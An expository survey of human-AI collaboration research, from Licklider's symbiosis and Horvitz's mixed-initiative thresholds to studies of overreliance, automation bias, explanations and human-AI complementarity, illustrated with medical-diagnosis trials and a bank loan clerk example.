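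Licklider had kept a record of his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, mostly by searching, calculating and plotting. He once spent several hours converting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the same thinking would have taken him about a seventh of the time. That is an upper limit on the time saved, and it comes from one man observing himself, a sample he admitted was inadequate. It also assumes that people learn nothing from the preparation, which Endsley and Kiris's experiment on passive processing makes doubtful.

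In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, think of hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle unlikely situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the results. This division of work resembles the Fitts list, but Licklider expected the person and the computer to pass a problem back and forth many times. He thought their contributions would sometimes be inseparable.

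J.C.R. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. He distinguished symbiosis from tools that extend a person's arm or eye, and from "semi-automatic" systems, in which people do whatever engineers failed to automate. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. The interim could last 10 years or 500, and people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

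In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined augmenting someone's intellect as increasing their ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The computer was only one part of the system he wanted to improve, along with the person, the language they think in, their other physical tools, their methods and their training.

Engelbart illustrated the idea with an architect who works at a screen with a computer "clerk" and starts every step himself. The architect enters the walls and floors of a building on a steep hillside, and the clerk redraws the view. When he checks whether sunlight reflected from the windows will dazzle drivers, the clerk calculates that one window will do so between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

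Another of his examples is a writing machine that can quickly copy passages from old drafts. At first it only saves typing. But a writer who can rearrange text easily can also put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, and may start keeping files of material to reuse. Engelbart expected the largest gains to come from such changes in method. This makes a new tool hard to evaluate, because people who try it for an hour will mostly use it to do their old work faster.

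Neither Licklider nor Engelbart proposed that the computer be an equal, though researchers often trace two opposing traditions to these texts. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, credits Licklider with the idea of the computer as an equal partner and Engelbart with that of the computer as a tool. Licklider did want people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, but he gave it a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant, and he left the goals to people, at least at first.

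### Direct control or delegation

By the 1990s ordinary users could control software by pointing at things on a screen, and researchers disagreed about whether the software should also act unprompted. Ben Shneiderman, whose later two-dimensional framework separates control from automation, debated this twice in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

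Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, make quick and reversible changes, and see the effect at once. He showed a display of about 4,700 young offenders, with age on one axis and the number of days until a decision on their treatment on the other. The rules allowed 25 days, and the display clearly showed that many cases had taken longer. It also contained odd lines of points, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on them showed that they were young people from one county, brought in on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice.

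Maes defended *software agents*, programs that learn a user's interests, keep running while the user does something else, and take the initiative. She argued that people would need them because the Web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of than they could manage. She added that people would not want to do some tasks themselves even with a perfect interface, and gave repairing her car's engine as an example.

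One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and keep the price high until near the end of two months. The user gave up control of the haggling but could lose at most $3 on a bad deal.

Maes pointed out that she and Shneiderman had each chosen examples that suited their case. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people looking for things on the Web. She had also chosen problems where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. A user can dismiss a poor web page suggestion at a glance, so her examples don't show that people should delegate decisions about medical treatment or loans.

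Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass them, and that people need to understand what an agent does. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table" if the visible interface stayed predictable, much as a driver can press the accelerator without knowing how the engine adjusts itself. They still disagreed about whether software should offer something the user hadn't asked for.

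### When to act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, treats who should take the initiative as a question to answer case by case. In a *mixed-initiative* design, either the person or the machine may start, take over or hand back a piece of work. The paper lists twelve principles for such designs. Several deal with uncertainty. A system should estimate what the user wants, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask the user when that is worthwhile. Other principles limit the damage from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily and refine its results, and the system should do less when it is less certain.

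He tried the principles in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want an appointment. If it acted, it looked for a date and time, opened her calendar and drafted an appointment. If it could not find a definite time, it showed her the most relevant day, week or month. She could correct the draft and save it, so she still decided on the appointment even when the software had started the work.

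LookOut could also ask before acting. In one version, an animated character asked aloud and listened for an answer. It waited longer if it detected a "hmmm", and disappeared with an apologetic gesture if the user did not reply. Horvitz also recorded how long several people spent on emails before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering help with those.

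To choose between acting, asking and waiting, Horvitz used *expected utility*, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Here are some invented values for one email:

| What the software does | Value if she wants an appointment | Value if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts: opens the calendar with a draft | 1 | 0 |
| Asks whether she wants one | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Waits | 0.4 | 1 |

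Waiting is worth 0.4 when she wants an appointment because she can still make it by hand. Asking costs her a moment either way, and more of a nuisance if she had no such plan. If p is the probability that she wants the appointment, the expected values are:

- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Asking: p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.1p
- Waiting: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The software should therefore wait when p is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act when it is higher. If the software could not ask, it would have to switch from waiting to acting at 0.625, where acting would be wrong more than a third of the time.

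The upper threshold rises when a mistaken action does more harm. Suppose acting means sending an invitation to everyone named in the email, and an unwanted invitation scores −1 instead of 0. Acting is then worth 2p − 1, and the software should ask until p reaches about 0.89. If an unwanted invitation scores −9, the software should ask until p reaches about 0.98. (Horvitz put all values on a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling these to fit would not change the thresholds.) The lower threshold stays at 0.43 because it depends only on the values of asking and waiting.

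If the user is concentrating hard and this lowers the value of asking by an extra 0.1 in either case, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.67. If the extra reduction is 0.14 instead, asking is never the best choice. The rule explains why the same question can be helpful in the morning and irritating an hour before a deadline.

It is only as good as the estimate of p. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one in ten of a user's real emails is relevant, a score of 0.8 that was accurate for the training mix would correspond to a probability of about 0.31, and software that used the uncorrected score would act when it should wait. Designers can correct for this if they know the real proportion, and LookOut could keep learning from the user's own email.

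The values are harder to determine. Users could set them, or set the two thresholds directly, but few people know what value to give an interruption. Horvitz's rule, as stated, also applies to one email at a time, although a tenth question in an hour probably annoys people more than the first. He did not report whether people using LookOut made appointments faster or with fewer mistakes. Even so, the idea has lasted, and Mutlu's university course presents Horvitz's work as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

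### Is the machine a teammate?

Software that starts work and asks questions can seem like a colleague, and many researchers now write about human-AI teams. Shneiderman argued in 2020 that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners, and that designers will build better computers if they stop thinking of them that way. His argument depends on claims about responsibility, control and expectations, some of which are stronger than others.

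Teammates share responsibility for their joint work, but a computer cannot be held responsible for anything. In 1997 Shneiderman argued that programmers or operators cause computer failures, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents hides this. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general.

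An accident at one of the debates supports her view. Maes had suggested that an autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with Shneiderman's camera, and almost every picture was unusable because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility for not explaining the camera, and suggested that Wexelblat and the manufacturer might share the rest. He did not have to decide whether the camera was a tool or an agent. People can still name who is responsible when a machine is called a teammate, though the label may help an organisation avoid doing so.

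The second claim is that people lose control to a teammate, because colleagues negotiate and sometimes act on their own. But Shneiderman's own example of the teammate view is the work of Matthew Johnson and his co-authors, whose interdependence analysis requires that people can see, predict and redirect what a machine does. Members of human teams also have unequal authority, as when a junior clerk proposes a loan that only the manager can approve. Software can separate initiative from authority too, as LookOut's drafts show. The objection does apply to designs that give the machine the final say, but engineers can build such designs whether or not they call the machine a teammate.

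A better reason to avoid the word "teammate" is that it can lead people to expect too much of the software. A clerk who thinks of her loan software as a colleague may expect it to notice that she has misread a payslip, or to warn her when a case is unlike any it has handled before. If it does neither, she will check too little. Shneiderman argued in 1997 that human-like presentation misleads designers as well as users.

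Researchers on human-AI teaming reply that a team has to build accurate expectations. Tong describes their idea of a *shared mental model*, the overlap in what team members know about the task, the equipment, each other's skills and who does what. In human teams, better shared models have been associated with better performance. At the loan desk, the bank might tell the clerk that the software often misjudges seasonal income and that she decides disputed cases. It might also give the software a record of the kinds of cases she handles well.

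This is good advice, but the evidence for it comes from people working with other people. The bank could also give the clerk the same information in a tool's manual. To test whether the word "teammate" matters, researchers could give two groups of clerks identical software, introduce it to one group as a tool and to the other as a teammate, and plant some errors. They could then compare how many errors each group catches and whom it blames for those it misses. Shneiderman closed the 1997 debate by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks, and such studies are still needed to resolve this dispute.

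He also worries, more practically, that designers who model a system on a human colleague will overlook what only a computer can do, such as showing 4,700 cases at a glance. A designer who starts from a conversation between two people might never think of that display.

*Automation* describes another comparison for people who build semi-autonomous vehicles, the "H-metaphor", which likens sharing control with a machine to riding a horse. On a familiar route, the rider can hold the reins loosely and leave the footing to the horse. If the horse goes the wrong way, the rider tightens the reins and directs it more closely. Throughout the ride, each can feel what the other is doing. A horse takes plenty of initiative, but nobody holds it responsible for the choice of destination. The comparison fits many AI systems better than either "tool" or "teammate", except that a rider learns from experience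 what a horse will do, and an update can change how software behaves overnight.

### An AI that calls on the person

In all these designs the person usually decides what needs doing next. Engelbart called this the *executive capability*, the ability to choose the right step at the right time, and his architect has it throughout. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave it to the AI in *Human Tool*. Their system breaks a job into steps, does most of them itself, and calls on the person much as an AI agent calls on a search engine or a calculator.

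To do this, the system needs a description of the user. The day before the experiment, each participant answered eight questions about their skills, their knowledge and the decisions they wanted to keep. The AI then assigned each step to itself or to the user. It was meant to call on the user for judgement or creativity, knowledge and preferences it lacked, and decisions that required the user's permission or responsibility.

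Thirty-two people aged 21 to 35 took part. Half planned trips, such as a three-day trip for four people from Las Vegas to Santa Maria on a budget of $3,700, and the other half outlined stories. Everyone did two 15-minute tasks, one with the Human Tool system and one with an ordinary assistant that they had to direct themselves. Both systems used GPT-4o and the same interface, and Tang and colleagues varied the order.

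| Measure | Human Tool | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trip plans: accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story outlines: score given by an AI | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story outlines: share of comparisons won, judged by people | 61% | 37% |
| Story outlines: mental effort reported by the writer | 70.6 | 87.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Trip planners also tended to report less effort, but that difference could have been due to chance. Several participants said they had to manage the work themselves with the ordinary assistant, prompting and checking it repeatedly. Some felt "carried along" by the other system's guidance.

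The experiment provides reasonable evidence that an AI can organise a short, low-stakes task better than an inexperienced user can. It cannot show that the person improved the result, because nobody tested the AI alone. If GPT-4o would have scored 90 per cent on the trips by itself, calling on the person made the plans worse. The experiment also didn't test people doing the tasks without AI.

It is also unclear which feature helped. Tang and colleagues describe the power to call on the user as the only difference between the two systems, but the AI with that power also had instructions to divide the job into steps, guide the user through them, criticise ideas, give encouragement and add the occasional emoji. An ordinary assistant that offered people a good checklist might have achieved much of the gain while leaving them to run the task.

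### Is the person still in charge?

Tang and colleagues insist that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce people's authority. The AI must seek the user's confirmation before it finishes, and they judge the system by whether the user is satisfied. But a system can serve someone's interests without leaving them in charge, as a hospital does when it treats an unconscious patient.

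The person has power under Chiodo and colleagues' strict test for human involvement, because different answers lead to different trips. But she doesn't control the questions. The AI might ask whether she prefers a cheaper hotel or a shorter journey, and never ask whether she would rather stay an extra day. It also decides which steps need her permission, guided by her answers to the questionnaire. If it wrongly decides that a step doesn't need her permission, she may never learn that there was a choice to make.

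At the loan desk, an AI might handle a whole application and ask the clerk only whether a certain hotel closes in winter. She says that it does. The AI then proposes a refusal and asks her to confirm it. She has a place in the loop and the power to say no, but she knows about one hotel and almost nothing about the applicant. (AI agents that ask for approval before risky steps raise the same difficulty, since someone has to decide which steps count as risky.)

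The remedy is fairly simple in principle, because the Human Tool system already keeps an agenda of finished, current and waiting steps, each marked as the AI's or the user's. A bank could show the clerk that agenda and let her claim any step, reopen a finished one or add a question of her own without waiting for the AI to prompt her. The AI would still do most of the organising, but the initiative would be mixed again. Tang and colleagues suggest a milder change, adding a few checkpoints that make the user's control more explicit. Either version needs a harder test than a pleasant 15-minute session. For example, researchers could have the AI mark an important decision as its own, then count how many people notice and take it back.

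## When people follow advice and when they override it

When the loan clerk reviews an AI's refusal, she can err by confirming one that the applicant didn't deserve or by overriding one that was sound. *Appropriate reliance* means following the machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | The clerk follows the advice | The clerk rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
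| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Trust is an attitude towards the system, whereas reliance is what someone does with a particular piece of advice. A clerk may distrust the software and still follow it because she has forty files to finish, or trust it and still overrule it in a case involving an employer she knows well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argued that trust ratings cannot measure whether people rely on AI appropriately.

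### What a rate of agreement leaves out

How often a bank clerk agrees with software is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how well the clerk supervises it. Suppose the software advises on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. One clerk follows its advice on exactly those 80. Her colleague follows it on 60 of the 80 where it is right and on all 20 where it is wrong. Both agree with the software 80 per cent of the time, but the first clerk makes no mistakes and her colleague makes 40, twice as many as the software would make alone.

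Sorting the decisions into the four boxes reveals this difference, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The clerk might have reached the same answer without it. Researchers therefore ask people for a judgement before they see the advice, and then calculate two shares, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025):

- Among the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did she switch to its answer?
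- Among the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did she keep her own answer?

Ideally, both shares would be 100 per cent. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging reliance on AI by its results. Two loan applications might be identical on paper, and a clerk might follow the software's recommendation to approve both. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the clerk's reliance would count as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the clerk's strategy, which is sound if she follows the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would.

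This is fairer to the clerk. But to know what to expect of the AI, the bank still needs to compare its past advice with what happened over many cases. Neither approach works well when experts can't agree on the right answer even afterwards. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that describing advice as either accepted or rejected is too narrow for decisions like treating sepsis, where a doctor may use one piece of the information and ignore the rest.

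### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called using automation too much "misuse" and using it too little "disuse", according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two mistakes it causes. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on wrong advice. A clerk might make the first mistake by missing an altered payslip because no warning appeared. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

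*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe forecasters who chose a human's predictions over those of a more accurate statistical model. People became more averse to the model after seeing it perform, even if they saw it beat the human, because they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

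One person can show both tendencies. A clerk might accept the software's estimates for months without opening a file, until it rejects a surgeon because it misread a £90,000 salary as £900. For the next month, the clerk overrides the software whenever she has a doubt, including many times when it is right. She might also defer to it on company accounts, which she finds difficult, and overrule it on seasonal workers, whom she thinks she understands. Her average rate of agreement could look sensible even if she relies on the software too much in some cases and too little in others.

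In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, those who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI's advice. This protected them from some of the AI's errors but may also have led them to ignore accurate advice.

People sometimes reject good advice for reasons other than aversion. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists assessed 200 heart scans with and without an AI. The AI correctly identified all 100 patients with a severely narrowed valve, but the cardiologists' diagnoses were no more accurate with its help. They did refer more patients for further tests when they had the AI, so they may have taken its advice seriously without being willing to adopt its diagnosis. Sometimes doctors don't use the tool. Imperial College London's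 *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* attributes the device's limited benefit in practice to low uptake and problems fitting it into doctors' routines.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

A clerk or doctor who supervises an AI needs to notice when it stops being reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI they believed had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the advice so that it got worse after every ten recordings. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was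 wrong.

| Recordings | How often the AI was right | How often the physicians were right with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | More often than the AI, less often than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | More often than the AI, less often than unaided |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

The same people made both kinds of mistake. In the first block, they scored below the 90 per cent they would have got by following every recommendation, so they must have rejected some good advice. In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong, so they should have rejected every recommendation. They scored 58 per cent, so they ended up agreeing with the AI about four times in ten.

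Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. There is no sign that judging first protected them, though it should have helped by giving them their own answer to compare with the AI's. In the last block they scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that this gap could be due to chance.

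Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout in the group that judged first. Even so, those physicians rated their confidence in their first judgements lower over time. Across both groups, the average trust rating for the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while the AI's accuracy fell from 90 per cent to zero, and confidence fell sooner than trust. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

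Real faults are rarely this extreme, and subtler ones would be harder to notice. Doctors in busy clinics also have less time, though having the patient in the room gives them more information than a recording would.

Seeing what happens to patients may not be enough for physicians to notice that advice is wrong either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told physicians that an AI had classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, so the physicians could have worked out from the results that the classification was wrong, but they kept trusting it. In a second experiment, physicians also failed to notice that the treatment did nothing for anyone.

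### Does it help to judge first?

Earlier research had been more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make a choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Psychologists call such designs, which are meant to make people think, *cognitive forcing*.

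| | Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall performance. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who had to think first found the right ingredient slightly less often, roughly 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. Participants also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted more, so a company that chooses software by asking users what they prefer may end up with a design that makes overreliance worse.

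The evidence for having people judge first was also weaker than the main result suggests. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results from three designs and found no significant differences among them.

Forcing may have helped with meals and not with heart sounds because only the meal task let people check the AI's explanation. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, it had failed to recognise something on the plate, and its explanation listed what it had recognised. Anyone who looked at the picture again could see the rice it had missed. The physicians saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so they had no explanation to check against what they had heard.

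Other studies disagree about whether people should make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer first. But deferring more is harmful only when the AI is wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for those who worked on the case first. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, so deferring to it was usually a good idea.

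A bank could still benefit from asking its clerks to judge cases before seeing the software's advice. It would learn how often the advice changes their minds and in which direction, and the clerks would stay in practice. But it should not count on this to catch the software's mistakes.

### Physicians with language models

When people have access to a model that outperforms them, underreliance can matter more than overreliance. The best-known example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial run in late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders gave points for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

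The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 per cent. The trial did not test whether the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the proposed explanations, including poor prompting and physicians' attachment to their first idea, remain hypotheses. The comparison also somewhat favoured the model. The researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and the scoring rewarded thorough written answers, which busy physicians might not have bothered to write.

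Later trials mostly found larger benefits:

| Study | Participants | Score without AI | Score with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* | 68 medical students | 32% | 78% | Not compared |

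The percentages are not directly comparable because the students' score is simply the share of correct diagnoses. *From Tool to Teammate* responded to the 2024 result by giving clinicians a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working together on a diagnosis. These clinicians gained much more than Goh's physicians had but still scored below the model.

The kind of task also matters. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients rather than diagnosing them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

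The people who know least about a subject seem to gain most from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians assessed five cases of rare blood disease, then reassessed them with a model's suggestions. Specialists did better than the others at first, but there was no significant difference between the groups after they saw the suggestions. Some of the improvement may have come from assessing the cases a second time. Physicians who lack the knowledge to reach a diagnosis alone will also often be unable to recognize a wrong suggestion.

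Training may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had received 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Half of them received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases, and the training did not prevent automation bias.

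Several of these trials used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. When a model is better, overriding it is more likely to be a mistake, and physicians have fewer errors to catch, so they may find it as hard to stay alert as the operator of a plant that almost never fails.

### What explanations do

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people decide when to follow advice. If software shows how it arrived at a refusal, a clerk should be able to spot faulty reasoning and reject the conclusion. But in several experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was right. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign of competence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already agree with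 its conclusion.

Even people who read an AI's explanation carefully can misjudge its advice. They may accept bad advice because the explanation is believable, or reject good advice because they spot a flaw in the explanation.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Accuracy was 5 points higher with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation, and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but either of these differences could have been due to chance.

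Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses more often when they were given a list of alternatives than when they were given a diagnosis alone, although a list ought to encourage an open mind. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for a wrong diagnosis given alone.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 per cent of the cases against 75 per cent, so some of the benefit came from better advice. In cases where the three kinds of output were all correct or all incorrect, the step-by-step version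 had no significant advantage.

Fok and Weld propose that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out that the critic hated the film.

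Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In all five where it did, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with AI did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they classified the explanations.

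Experiments had already begun to test the idea more directly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

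Highlighting the AI's suggested route through a maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. In a small maze, a person can find the exit almost as quickly as they can check the route. In a large one, following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check and helped less. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for a correct answer, so overreliance is partly a choice about whether checking is worth the effort.

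The same calculation applies at the loan desk. Suppose the clerk's time costs £20 an hour, the software is wrong about one application in twenty, and each mistake costs the bank £60. If she catches every mistake, checking an application prevents £3 of losses on average. Reading the whole file takes her 12 minutes and costs £4, so it isn't worth doing. If the software links each figure to the line of the payslip or bank statement it came from, she can check the application in two minutes for about 67p, which makes checking worthwhile.

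A chart showing that income contributed 40 per cent to the software's decision and debts 35 per cent would not save her any of those 12 minutes, because she would still have to open the file to find out whether the income and debt figures were correct.

Routes in the maze experiments were unusually easy to check because every wrong one contained a visible error, but nobody can check in advance whether a borrower will repay. The links would help the clerk catch a salary listed as £900 instead of £90,000, but not a wrong estimate based on correct figures.

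## When a team beats both of its members

The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did better with a language model than without it, but worse than the model alone. Their improvement is called *human augmentation*. They did not achieve *complementarity*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call complementarity "synergy".

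If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, augmentation alone justifies giving her the tool. A bank that can choose between a clerk, software and the two together needs to know whether the clerk and software are complementary. If they are not, the bank would get more decisions right by using only the stronger of the two. It has to test all three arrangements to find out, but many experiments never test the AI alone.

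### A thousand applications

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 old applications and knows the right answer to each. Working alone, the clerk gets 800 right and the software gets 850 right. These totals don't show how well they could do together, because that depends on whether they get the same applications wrong. Here are two possibilities:

| | Mostly different errors | Mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
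| Both right | 700 | 790 |
| Only the clerk right | 100 | 10 |
| Only the software right | 150 | 60 |
| Neither right | 50 | 140 |
| **Right with perfect choosing** | **950** | **860** |
| **Share of disagreements the clerk must settle correctly to beat the software** | **More than 60%** | **More than about 86%** |

In this example, the clerk accepts any answer on which she and the software agree, and otherwise picks one of their two answers. If their errors are mostly different, they disagree on 250 applications. They agree on the right answer for 700, which is 150 fewer than the software gets right alone, so the team beats the software only if she chooses correctly on more than 150 of the 250. She would get exactly 150 right by always siding with the software. If she tossed a coin, the team would get about 825 right in total, which is worse than the software alone.

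If the clerk and the software make mostly the same errors, they disagree on only 70 applications. To beat the software's 850 right answers, the clerk has to settle more than 60 of these disagreements correctly, and even if she settles all 70 correctly, she adds only ten right answers.

A team therefore needs members who make different errors and some way of knowing whom to believe. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for complementarity from the same kind of table and show that it depends on each side correcting the other's errors. At the loan desk, the team beats the software only if the clerk corrects more of the software's mistakes than she overrules of its right answers.

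They also cite an earlier proof that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers uses only each side's overall accuracy. A bank that knows only the totals of 800 and 850 can do no better than to follow the software every time. To do better, it needs to know something about the individual case, such as whether the applicant does seasonal work.

### What the experiments found

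In the 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI that was not generative. In October 2026, the same researchers published a second analysis, covering only generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results.

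Both analyses use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. It includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine experiments that measured different things, such as speed and accuracy. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means an improvement of 5.3 points.

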